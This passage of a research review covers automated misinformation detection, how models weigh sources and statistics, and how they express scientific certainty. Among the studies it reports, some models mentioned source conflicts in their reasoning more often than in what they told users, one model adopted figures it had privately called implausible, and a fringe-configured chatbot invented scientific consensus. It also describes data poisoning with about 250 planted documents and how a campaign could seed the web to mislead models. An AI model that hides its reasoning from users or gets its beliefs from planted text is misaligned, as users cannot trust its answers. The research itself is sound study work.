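| Fake experts | Structural | 7 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Anecdote | Structural | 24 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
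| Conspiracy theory | Structural | 22 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Cherry picking | Structural | 31 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Oversimplification | Background knowledge | 20 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Misrepresentation | Background knowledge | 22 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Slothful induction | Background knowledge | 25 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| False equivalence | Structural | 8 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The classifier's perfect score on fake experts is based on just seven texts, so it is weak evidence that the classifier detects them reliably. It scored lowest on false equivalence, probably because it had only 52 examples to learn from.

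The classifier had difficulty with slothful induction, which means reaching a conclusion while ignoring relevant evidence, even though there were plenty of examples. For example, one writer calculated that at the current rate of ice loss, the sea would take a thousand years to rise by 5 cm. The arithmetic is correct, and a reader must know that sea level rise is accelerating to find the fault. The classifier also had to distinguish slothful induction from cherry picking, in which the writer cites a convenient piece of evidence rather than none. Many texts contain several fallacies, but the classifier could give each text only one label.

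Recognizing that a writer has left out contrary data requires knowing that the data exist, so cherry picking is an odd thing to call structural. The classifier scored 0.77 on it, probably because it had learned what cherry picking usually looks like in climate arguments, such as a mention of a single year.

### Newer models and expert labels

Allaham, Lokmanoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLMs for Governance with Human Oversight*, tested 16 models on the five broad CARDS categories. GPT-4o, prompted with the instructions that human labellers had used, reached a macro F1 of 0.75, close to the 0.77 of a much smaller model that the CARDS team had trained for the task. The older GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 with a prompt alone, but 0.84 after the researchers trained it on 23,436 labelled paragraphs for about $107. The best freely downloadable model scored 0.28, but the researchers could run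 only small ones and replaced unusable answers with random labels.

They then tested the trained GPT-3.5 on 914 new paragraphs from climate articles that had spread widely on Facebook and X in 2022. Two specialists in climate communication also labelled them. The model's labels matched the specialists' final labels as closely as the specialists' own labels had matched each other, with a score of 0.89 in both cases on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The specialists found no false claim in 491 of the paragraphs, and the model wrongly flagged about 6% of those.

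The model labelled 14 paragraphs as playing down the effects of climate change, but the specialists agreed about only eight. It tended to wrongly flag statements about effects on animals and plants, possibly because the training data had too few examples on that subject. It also missed false claims about human health because it had no label for them.

*ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) reports on a harder competition that used the narrower CARDS claims. Four people labelled 958 claims from social media, about 71% of them as "no disinformation". Qwen3-8B, a small model prompted to choose a broad category before a narrow one, had the best macro F1, at 0.625. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, scored 0.583, but it came first, with 0.844, when the organisers weighted each category by how common it was. GPT-5.1 was therefore better than Qwen3-8B on common types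 of claim and worse on rare ones.

The competing systems did worst on the claim that climate science is unreliable, with F1 scores from 0.22 to 0.62. Human labellers also agreed least on this category, among those with enough examples to compare. It is the category closest to "the science isn't settled", and a remark about the limits of climate models can be either denial or ordinary caution. The systems' most common wrong answer was "no disinformation", so they missed misleading claims more often than they flagged text that contained none.

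Extra context can help classifiers. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse*, grouped TikTok comments into six profiles, including "pro-science" and "conspiratorial", and told their classifiers which profile each comment matched. This improved three of the four types of classifier they tested, while the gain for the fourth could have been chance. But the labels they scored against came from another classifier, and people checked only 100 of them. A classifier built this way might also be more likely to flag a sincere question as misleading because conspiracy theorists ask it too.

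### Searching for a narrative

Any fixed list of labels will miss arguments that people haven't made yet. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative*, avoid this problem by searching for texts instead of classifying them. A user types in the core message of a narrative, such as "carbon dioxide is plant food". A language model then writes ten short texts that make this point in different ways, and the program ranks a collection of real texts by how close they are in meaning to the invented ones. To make the invented texts more realistic, the model first receives summaries of themes that software has found in other, unlabelled texts.

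They score the ranking by *mean average precision*. For each relevant text in the ranked list, they calculate what share of the texts up to and including it are relevant, and then average those shares. If the only three relevant texts are in positions 1, 3 and 6, the shares are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the average is 0.72. The final score is the mean of these averages over all the narratives.

On the CARDS texts, the method scored 0.494, compared with 0.299 for a search by meaning without the invented texts and 0.080 for a keyword search. Someone would still have to read the results, because at that score many irrelevant texts rank near the top. But a journalist who notices a new argument could see how far it has spread without waiting for anyone to label examples and train a classifier.

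The summaries at least broadly matched the experts' categories for 11 of the 17 narratives, although the software had not been given the categories. The summary for the narrative that clean energy won't work was backwards and favoured technological solutions, because supporters and opponents of renewable energy both write about solar panels, wind turbines and cost.

### Test sets without honest criticism

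The FLICC test can't measure how often a model finds fallacies in sound arguments, because all 256 texts contain a fallacy and "no fallacy" isn't one of the labels. A model that found a fallacy in everything it read could still get a perfect score. GPT-4 answered "None" for four texts and was automatically wrong each time.

CARDS is better in this respect, because about 60% of its test paragraphs contain none of the listed claims. But those paragraphs come from the same 53 contrarian websites as the rest, and they aren't a sample of sound criticism. Allaham and colleagues' social media articles all came from sources with a strong right-wing bias or a poor reputation for accuracy, and the team acknowledges that the model's performance on outlets such as *The New York Times* is an open question.

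Choosing texts by their source creates another risk. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) takes its examples of disinformation from websites that experts consider unreliable, such as NaturalNews. A classifier trained on its data set could learn to recognise the style of those websites instead of false claims.

A good test of a fallacy detector needs sound arguments that have the same form as a fallacy. For instance, quoting a climatologist about the climate has the same form as quoting a talk-show host about it, but only the talk-show host is a fake expert. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) took 183 supposedly valid texts from four fallacy test sets, and two independent annotators found only three sound arguments with the form of a fallacy. The other texts were mostly opinions, fragments, off-topic remarks and arguments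 of some other form.

Singh and colleagues then had a language model write the missing arguments. One classifier had wrongly flagged 16.6% of the valid texts originally in one test set, and it flagged 58.9% of the new valid texts.

To check whether the classifier was reacting to something odd about machine-written text, the researchers had the same model write a second group of arguments on the same topics but with a different form. If so, both groups should have received the original fallacy's label about equally often. The classifier gave that label to only 0.4% of the second group, and 86% of the time it chose the fallacy that matched the argument's new form. It could recognise an appeal to authority but not whether the authority was qualified. Three large language models that hadn't trained on these test sets showed the same pattern. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) also found that nine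 language models missed almost no fallacies but called many sound sentences fallacious.

### Doctors and vaccine messages

Research on vaccine messages gives a more realistic picture of false accusations. For *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (dos Santos, Reis and colleagues, 2026), four medical professionals labelled 950 messages from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil. They classed 286 as misinformation. The other 664 include 84 on which they were evenly split. GPT-5.1 received eight labelled examples before it judged each message. The table compares it with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that the researchers trained on these labels. The counts and d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

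| | Misinformation caught, out of 286 | Other messages wrongly flagged, out of 664 | Macro F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 267 | 173 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Logistic regression | 202 | 82 | 0.79 | 1.7 |

GPT-5.1 and logistic regression have the same F1 score, but GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged twice as many messages. Its higher d′ means it was better at telling the two kinds of message apart, so the extra errors came from flagging messages more readily. If developers could reduce that tendency to the level of logistic regression, GPT-5.1 should catch about 84% of the misinformation, compared with 71% for logistic regression.

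The models often flagged messages as misinformation because of their tone. Of the 20 models the researchers tested, 18 flagged an angry message that blamed deaths on a politician's refusal to buy vaccines, and 17 flagged a message that only urged people to watch two scientists talk about vaccination. The doctors had classed neither message as misinformation.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One message said that China had admitted its COVID-19 vaccines weren't very effective. The doctors classed it as misinformation, and 16 models did not flag it. Those models may have been right, because in April 2021 the head of China's disease control agency said publicly that the vaccines' protection was not very high, although he later said that people had misunderstood him.

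*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which covers cancer misinformation on Reddit, has separate labels for accepting a false claim, rejecting it, asking about it, and mixtures of these. A model trained on these more precise labels has a better chance of learning that a worried question isn't an endorsement, which would protect people who are only asking.

### "The trials were too small"

Better labels can't solve every problem, because the same statement can be right about one question and wrong about another. Saying that the compression stocking trials "were too small" is right if the question is whether stockings prevent deaths, but wrong if it is whether they prevent blood clots. The mistaken version would count as an impossible expectation in FLICC, which has no label for the correct one.

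A program can't tell correct uses of the sentence from misleading ones without information on which outcome the writer means, how common that outcome is and how many people took part. More examples of the sentence wouldn't help, because if half the people who write it are right, a classifier given only the sentence can't do better than chance.

Even a correct label doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. Researchers face the same difficulty with greenwashing, where companies mislead the public about their environmental record. In *Detecting Greenwashing*, Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025) note that companies often do this by mistake. They reviewed 61 works and found that no data set of verified cases exists. Researchers have trained models to detect possible signs of greenwashing, such as vague promises or an unusually positive tone, without checking those signs against real cases.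 Calamai and colleagues recommend building a data set from the findings of regulators, courts and investigative journalists. A data set of doubt campaigns could also use court findings, though it would be biased towards American manufacturers whose customers could sue.

### Uses that don't require an accusation

These classifiers are useful for measuring what people are saying. Allaham and colleagues' model labelled 856,722 paragraphs, far more than a team of specialists could read. Occasional errors matter less in a count than in a reply to one person. A consistent mistake, such as the one about animals and plants, would still distort the count.

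Language models can also reduce the work of human reviewers. If doctors had read only the messages that GPT-5.1 flagged, they would have checked 440 instead of 950 and missed 19 of the 286 pieces of misinformation. A reviewer can then clear wrongly flagged messages before anyone accuses the people who wrote them.

CARDS is probably more useful than FLICC for a chatbot. From the CARDS label "ice isn't melting", the chatbot can work out that it should look up the sea ice records. It can apply the FLICC label "cherry picking" only after it has read them.

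## Training models to weigh sources and evidence

After a model has looked up the relevant records, it still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Models are often better at spotting a weak source or a bad number than at adjusting their conclusions to account for it. Experiments from 2026 measured this gap, and some included attempts to close it.

### Impossible numbers in a group chat

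Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, a senior colleague, a bank, an analyst and one of a company's customers each estimated the share of customers that the company keeps, and the researchers varied how the analyst's message was written. Other versions concerned the return on an advertising campaign and the spread of a disease.

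Sometimes the analyst gave only a number. Other times the analyst also described a sensible method, using 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, and added either a normal confidence interval or an impossibly narrow one. For an estimate of 75%, the impossible interval ran from 74.97% to 75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, which is nearly 60 times as wide.

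When the models reviewed the analyst's message on its own, each named this flaw at least 95% of the time. Most also caught an implausibly high correlation in the disease version. They rarely noticed that the p-value in the advertising version was impossibly low. That version compared two groups of seven regions. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two such groups, so the p-value couldn't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. The models also criticised every valid message, so criticism was little evidence that they had detected a flaw unless they named the right one.

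In the group chat, Pradhan and Goley measured how much weight a model gave the analyst. The weight was 0 if the model's answer matched the average of the other sources and 1 if it matched the analyst's number. For example, if the others average 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model answers 54%, the weight is (54 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.85. When all the other sources disagreed with the analyst, adding valid statistics to a sensible method increased this weight. Adding impossible statistics produced an increase about 74% as large.

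Some models noticed the problem and used the number anyway. In one case Claude Opus 4.5 described the interval as "extraordinarily narrow" in its reasoning, then called the analyst's figure "the most methodologically rigorous" and adopted it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, found similar behavior in five models, including Claude Sonnet 5. They gave the models documents supporting wrong answers to questions the models could already answer correctly. The models usually adopted the wrong answer, except on one set of far-fetched documents. Only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict, and three models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

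Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of two open models. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the model read the analyst's message alone, but not when it read the whole chat. The activity during the chat did clearly indicate whether the method was sensible or just jargon. The researchers suggest that models learn from published text to recognise good methods but get little practice at checking numbers, because published statistics are nearly always consistent.

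Later training didn't solve the problem. In successive versions of the open model OLMo 3, the difference in weight between sensible methods and jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, but the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

### Warnings and blanket scepticism

Pradhan and Goley tested three warnings that a developer might use to fix this. One, which asked models to evaluate all sources critically, had little effect. Another, which asked them to check whether each source's statistics were consistent, made some models give less weight to valid statistics as well as impossible ones. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the weight on impossible statistics fell by 0.15 and the weight on valid ones by 0.17.

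Blanket scepticism in a model would help a doubt campaign. A sponsor who wants people to doubt a sound finding benefits when the model gives less weight to sound evidence, even if it also gives less weight to the sponsor's claims.

The third warning was a checklist of the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. The table shows the weight each model gave the analyst with and without the checklist. These weights are calculated from the published changes.

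| Model | Impossible statistics, no warning | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no warning | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

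With the checklist, all six models got better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones, although some also became stricter overall. The gap in trust between the two widened in every model, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 lost hardly any trust in valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because every model that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less, but this seems too pessimistic given the wider gaps.

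The checklist isn't a practical defence, because whoever writes it has to know in advance which flaws to expect. But it shows that models can use this ability while comparing sources, so training could build on it.

### Sources with a motive

The same experiment included hints that a source had something to gain. The analyst might mention having originally found the company as an investment, or a colleague might mention that the advertising agency wanted to double its fee because of the results. On average, these hints raised the weight on the analyst by only 0.018, while adding a sensible method and valid statistics to a bare claim changed it by 0.445.

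This is a weak test of whether language models respond to motives, because the hints were indirect and some weren't conflicts of interest. In the disease version, one supposed conflict was that the analyst's model had predicted the previous surge two weeks early, which is a reason to trust it. The result doesn't show that a language model would ignore a plain statement that a manufacturer paid for a study.

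In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025), Wu, Oktar and colleagues tested whether models account for a source's motives. In simple experiments borrowed from psychology, models discounted advice from biased sources much as people do. They did this less consistently when judging realistic sponsored advertisements, but improved when the researchers prompted them to consider the source's intentions and incentives. The prompt probably helped because the advertisements contained many other details that could distract a model from who was paying. Even when a model notices a motive, it still has to judge correctly how much to discount what the source says.

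### Track records and copied reports

A source's track record is another reason to give it more or less weight. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), an older study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, found that the models expressed more confidence when evidence came from a reputable source, but their answers weren't always more accurate.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two observers gave conflicting reports. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped these histories and changed nothing else.

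If there are only two possible answers and nothing else favours either, the odds that the better observer's report is right are (7/8 × 1/2)/(1/8 × 1/2), or 7 to 1. A model that has to pick one answer should therefore always follow the better observer. Swapping the observers' histories should reverse its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

The table shows eight of the models. The last column shows how much more often each model accepted a conclusion when the supporting reports came from separate observations rather than the same one.

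| Model | Identified the better observer | Effect of swapping histories | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 4 points | 5 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 point | 9 points |
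| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |

All eight models could identify which observer had the better record, but some did not use the record when choosing an answer. A model that used one kind of information well could make little use of another. These effects also depend on the situation. In a simpler test of separate observations, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 42 points instead of 1.

In the simpler test, Qwen3.5-27B also treated copies as a model should. Its choices changed by only 6 points when a second person passed on a report it had already seen, and by a further 59 when that person had made a separate observation. Ten newspapers that reprint one press release should likewise count as one source.

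Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used this information. They first restated the relevant facts, then organised them into a structured record, and finally added a general rule for weighing evidence that didn't reveal the answer. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping histories rose from 1 point to 26 with the restatement, stayed at about 25 with the record, and reached 64 with the rule, a gain of 39.2 points over the record. In Qwen3.6-27B, the effect rose from 5 points to 14 with the restatement, 18 with the record, and 65 with the rule, a gain of 47.2 points over the record.

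The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to source histories under any of these conditions, although the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports were independent. All of these changes came from the prompt, so this study can't show whether training would make them permanent.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and attributed each fact to an invented source. Most models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences, even for types of source that the training hadn't included.

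This is encouraging, because a habit of ignoring repetition seems to carry over to new sources. But a preference for official sources is only a rough guide to reliability. Governments also cited the ghostwritten glyphosate review, and those citations would have led a model with this preference to give the review more weight.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers also need a way to reward a model for being as confident as the evidence warrants. If they reward it only for picking the right side, a model that is 70% sure earns nothing extra for reporting its doubt, and will learn to present genuinely uncertain questions as settled.

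The *Brier score* is one solution. It is the average of (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a claim has a true probability q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the model's forecast, and the first is zero only when p = q. If q is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.30 for 100%. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Many natural alternatives aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between p and the outcome, the expected penalty at q = 70% would be 0.42 for a forecast of 70% but only 0.30 for 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

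In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used proper scoring rules to train models on real biological data. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 training examples about how drugs affect genes, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with particular traits. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in a certain type of cancer cell.

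The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments, which may test the same drug in different cells, a similar drug, or something unrelated. It then states the probability that a hypothesis is supported, and the researchers score that probability against a measurement they held back. Half the hypotheses are supported, so always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model. They trained one version to state a probability in words, using the Brier score, and another to output only a number, using a different proper scoring rule. The table separates calibration from discrimination, which both affect the Brier score. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the hypotheses were supported. Discrimination is the chance that a supported hypothesis gets a higher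 probability than an unsupported one, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, before training | 0.297 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Ibis0, probability in words | 0.193 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, number only | 0.177 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

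GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 were reasonably good at telling which hypotheses were more likely, but they scored worse than if they had always answered 50%. Their probabilities were generally too low, partly because of how the researchers built the test. Only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene dependence measurements in the original data are positive, so it's not unreasonable for a model to expect most such hypotheses to fail. Telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration slightly but made them worse at telling which hypotheses were more likely.

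Training also changed how strongly the model reacted to each new result. Igoe and colleagues compared how much a model's stated odds changed with how much they should have changed given the outcomes. Without training or reasoning, Qwen3's updates were about eight times too large on the logarithmic scale used for Bayes factors. Updates were close to the right size in the version of Ibis0 that gives probabilities in words without reasoning first. A chatbot that overreacts as Qwen3 did could reverse its answer about a well-supported finding after reading one contrary study.

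### Why only calibration carried over

A model for judging scientific doubts will face subjects missing from its training. Igoe and colleagues tested for this by training the number-only version on two of the three fields and testing it on the third. Its Brier scores were 0.254 for drugs, 0.234 for gene dependence and 0.299 for genetic associations. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and lower is better, so the model beat that baseline only on gene dependence.

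These models kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration that training on all three fields would have given them, but almost none of the improvement in discrimination. Calibration probably carried over because half the hypotheses in each field were supported, so a model could learn a suitable range of probabilities in two fields and use it in the third. Discrimination depends on more specific knowledge. A model might have learned from the drug experiments that two drugs with the same mechanism tend to have similar effects, but that wouldn't help it judge a genetic association.

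Calibration might be worse outside the benchmark, because the proportion of true claims varies between subjects. A model trained on equal numbers of founded and unfounded doubts could learn to expect equal numbers everywhere. Developers should vary the proportion between subjects in the training data and give the model some information about it, such as how often similar claims have held up.

EDB-Bio also contains no deliberately misleading sources. Every item is a published measurement in a standard format, with no advertisements, hidden sponsors or selective quotations. Igoe and colleagues suggest that the same method could test how models respond to conflicts of interest, but haven't tried it yet.

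### Ten fringe physics papers

The other experiments tested how models weigh sources when nobody has told them whom to trust. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when whoever sets up a chatbot chooses which authorities it should trust. They configured two versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-5.1, one for questions about gravitational waves and one for questions about the fine-structure constant, a number (about 1/137) that describes the strength of electromagnetism.

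The researchers gave each version of the model ten papers from viXra, a website that hosts alternative physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative. They also told it not to compare the papers with mainstream research or give references that would lead back to viXra. They didn't retrain the model. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and writing the instructions took a few more.

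Physicists marked the answers out of ten for correctness. On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT's answers each scored between 6 and 10, while the fringe version's scored between 0 and 2. The results for the fine-structure constant were similar.

The fringe version's answers also described agreement that didn't exist. When the researchers asked whether a deeper law could explain the fine-structure constant, its answer was yes, with the claim that "across the literature" physicists consistently interpreted the constant that way. That literature was the ten papers, which derived the constant from packed spheres, knots, the golden ratio and chaos theory, among other things. One of them predicted 1/136.85, which differs from the measured value of about 1/137.036 by far more than the experimental error. A reader without access to the papers could not discover any of this.

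The model followed its instructions, so this experiment isn't evidence that it judges physics badly on its own. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the papers from the effect of the instructions. But training a model to weigh evidence well protects users only if the company that deploys it doesn't tell it to ignore most of the evidence.

### What a training set would hold

A training set for judging doubts should require a model to weigh a body of evidence, because a classifier that sees only one sentence can't distinguish a sound objection from a misleading one. The sample record below uses the saccharin dispute. The news story in item D is invented, and the rest follows the history of the case.

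| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | June 1977; the model sees nothing published later |
| Claim | Saccharin causes bladder cancer in people who consume normal amounts |
| Item A | A Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats given very high doses |
| Item B | A British study found no excess of bladder cancer deaths among people with diabetes, who used a lot of saccharin |
| Item C | A trade group's advertisement ridicules the rat study because a person would have to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match the dose |
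| Item D | A news story repeats the advertisement |
| Connections | C comes from an interested source and contains no new data; D is a copy of C |
| Outcome | False, according to later research |
| Did the evidence warrant doubt at the time? | Yes, because the rat result might not apply to people |
| Did the trade group mislead deliberately? | Cannot tell |
| Matched record | The same, except that item B reports a clear excess of deaths |

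The model would read the date, the claim and the four items, then state a probability. The other parts are for scoring. A probability of 20% would give a Brier score of 0.04, and 80% would give 0.64. Developers could also remove one item at a time. Removing D should not change the probability, and removing C should change it very little. The probability should be much higher in the matched record.

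This record is useful because the trade group was running a campaign but turned out to be right about people. A model that learned to reject everything trade groups say would score badly. The set would also need records in which the industry was wrong, as with the tobacco companies' denials, and records in which independent experts were wrong, as with the doctors who blamed ulcers on acid. Sound statistics should appear as often as impossible ones, so a model can't improve its score by distrusting all of them.

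Pradhan and Goley similarly suggest training on problems in which some of the information is invalid and the model has to check it. Matched records make this possible because they differ only in the number, so a model can't rely on style.

Historical records have a serious weakness because the outcomes are probably already in the model's training data. A language model asked about saccharin as of 1977 may simply reproduce what scientists concluded later. Developers could change the names and details, but famous cases would still be recognisable.

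Invented cases avoid this problem, and simulations like Weatherall and colleagues' could supply as many as developers need. A program could set whether a product is harmful, generate 20 studies, and have a simulated lobby group forward the four that suit it, as in the earlier example. Because the group's strategy is written into the program, the program can calculate the exact probability of harm given those four studies. In other records, an honest librarian could pick four studies at random, so the model has to consider how the studies were chosen.

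Invented cases can teach only the tactics their designers have thought of, so a training set should include real cases too. Developers should also keep some whole subjects out of training, because Igoe and colleagues' results suggest that success in familiar fields is a poor predictor of success in new ones.

Questions about intent need separate treatment because there is usually no later measurement to score the answers against, and the cases with internal documents come mostly from American lawsuits. For many records, the right answer will remain "cannot tell". Developers should reward a model for giving that answer, or it will learn to guess.

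### How a campaign could adapt

Sponsors can adapt to whatever models learn to check. Pradhan and Goley's results suggest that models already place a lot of trust in a source that describes a sensible method. If models start checking the numbers too, a sponsor can hire a competent statistician and publish consistent numbers. It can also fund sound studies of questions that suit its interests, and checking the numbers would not expose this.

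People who want to manufacture doubt could also seed the web with misleading articles. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can outweigh a source's credibility, and the Pravda network has shown that publishing millions of articles is feasible. Collins and colleagues point out that even a shift in the balance of online discussion could change models' output. They also cite research in which as few as 250 planted documents compromised models of several sizes. In the main tests, a hidden phrase made a model produce gibberish. Teaching a model a false claim about a well-studied subject could take many more documents, because they would compete with the accurate ones.

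The best defence against copies of the same study is to trace claims back to the original data and count each data set once. A sponsor could respond by funding many small studies instead of copying one, and publishing only those with results that suit it.

Sources can also exploit their track records. Suppose a health website is right 95% of the time about ordinary nutrition, but would call its sponsor's product safe whether or not it was. A model that applied the website's general record to the product would give the website's safety claim a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. The correct factor is 1, because the website would make that claim either way. Models should therefore judge a source's record separately on subjects where it has something to gain.

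If models gave less weight to anyone with an alleged conflict of interest, a campaign's sponsor could make them discount honest, independent researchers by accusing those researchers of seeking grants, publicity or work as expert witnesses. A model is harder to manipulate this way if it discounts only claims that rest on a source's word and gives full weight to data and calculations that others have checked.

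Developers could have a second model play the sponsor to look for such tricks before real sponsors find them. It would try to mislead the first model using only true statements, and its successful attempts would become new training records. The second model would also be very useful to a real campaign, so developers would have to keep it and its best arguments private.

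## What a model should say to someone who doubts

A model that has weighed the evidence correctly still has to explain it to the person who asked. It can create false balance by giving a poorly supported claim as much room as a well-supported one, or it can mislead by stating a tentative finding as fact. Developers have to correct both faults together, because a model trained only to avoid false balance may learn to sound certain about everything.

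### Too much balance, too much certainty

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues audited chatbots for false balance and other faults in a study for the journal *BMJ Open*. According to BMJ Group's April 2026 press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, in February 2025 they asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) ten questions on each of five subjects. The researchers rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that a person who followed them without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

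The researchers marked answers down for errors and omissions as well as false balance, so the share with false balance may be less than half. They wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Someone who asks which alternative treatments work will probably get a list, even if the right answer is that none of them do.

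The audited models are also nearly two years old. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer chatbots with questions about a wrist injury and found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers. None of those 8 answers came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. Wrist injuries attract much less misinformation than cancer or diet, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

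Tiller and colleagues found that the chatbots answered confidently throughout, with few caveats. A chatbot can therefore commit both faults in one answer, for example by stating with complete confidence that experts are divided.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what models do to tentative findings. They asked models to rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. The table shows the largest model tested from each of three companies. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

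| Model | Rewrite more certain | Rewrite less certain | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 30.5% |

Claude and Gemini strengthened findings more often than they weakened them, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite. An instruction to sound less sure would therefore help some models and make others worse. Belem and colleagues tried adding instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty. Across five mostly smaller models, these instructions reduced the share of news rewrites that misstated the researchers' certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases in certainty became about as common as decreases.

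These percentages depend on a fairly subjective judgement. People who compared the same pairs of sentences often disagreed about which sounded more certain, although GPT-5.4-mini matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did.

Models also rate sweeping statements as more credible than experts do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people and two models a set of research conclusions. Some were worded as general truths, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", while others were in the past tense or hedged. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated the general versions about one point more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.7 points more credible. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.2 points less credible than laypeople did.

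The experts may have been wrong about some sentences, since they saw none of the evidence, and the evidence for statins is strong. The models' choice of wording is more worrying. When Peters and colleagues asked how to report a finding that a treatment worked, 64% of people preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred the plain statement that the treatment is effective. ChatGPT-5 chose the plain statement 52% of the time, and in one explanation wrote that hedging could "dilute the message". DeepSeek usually agreed with the people.

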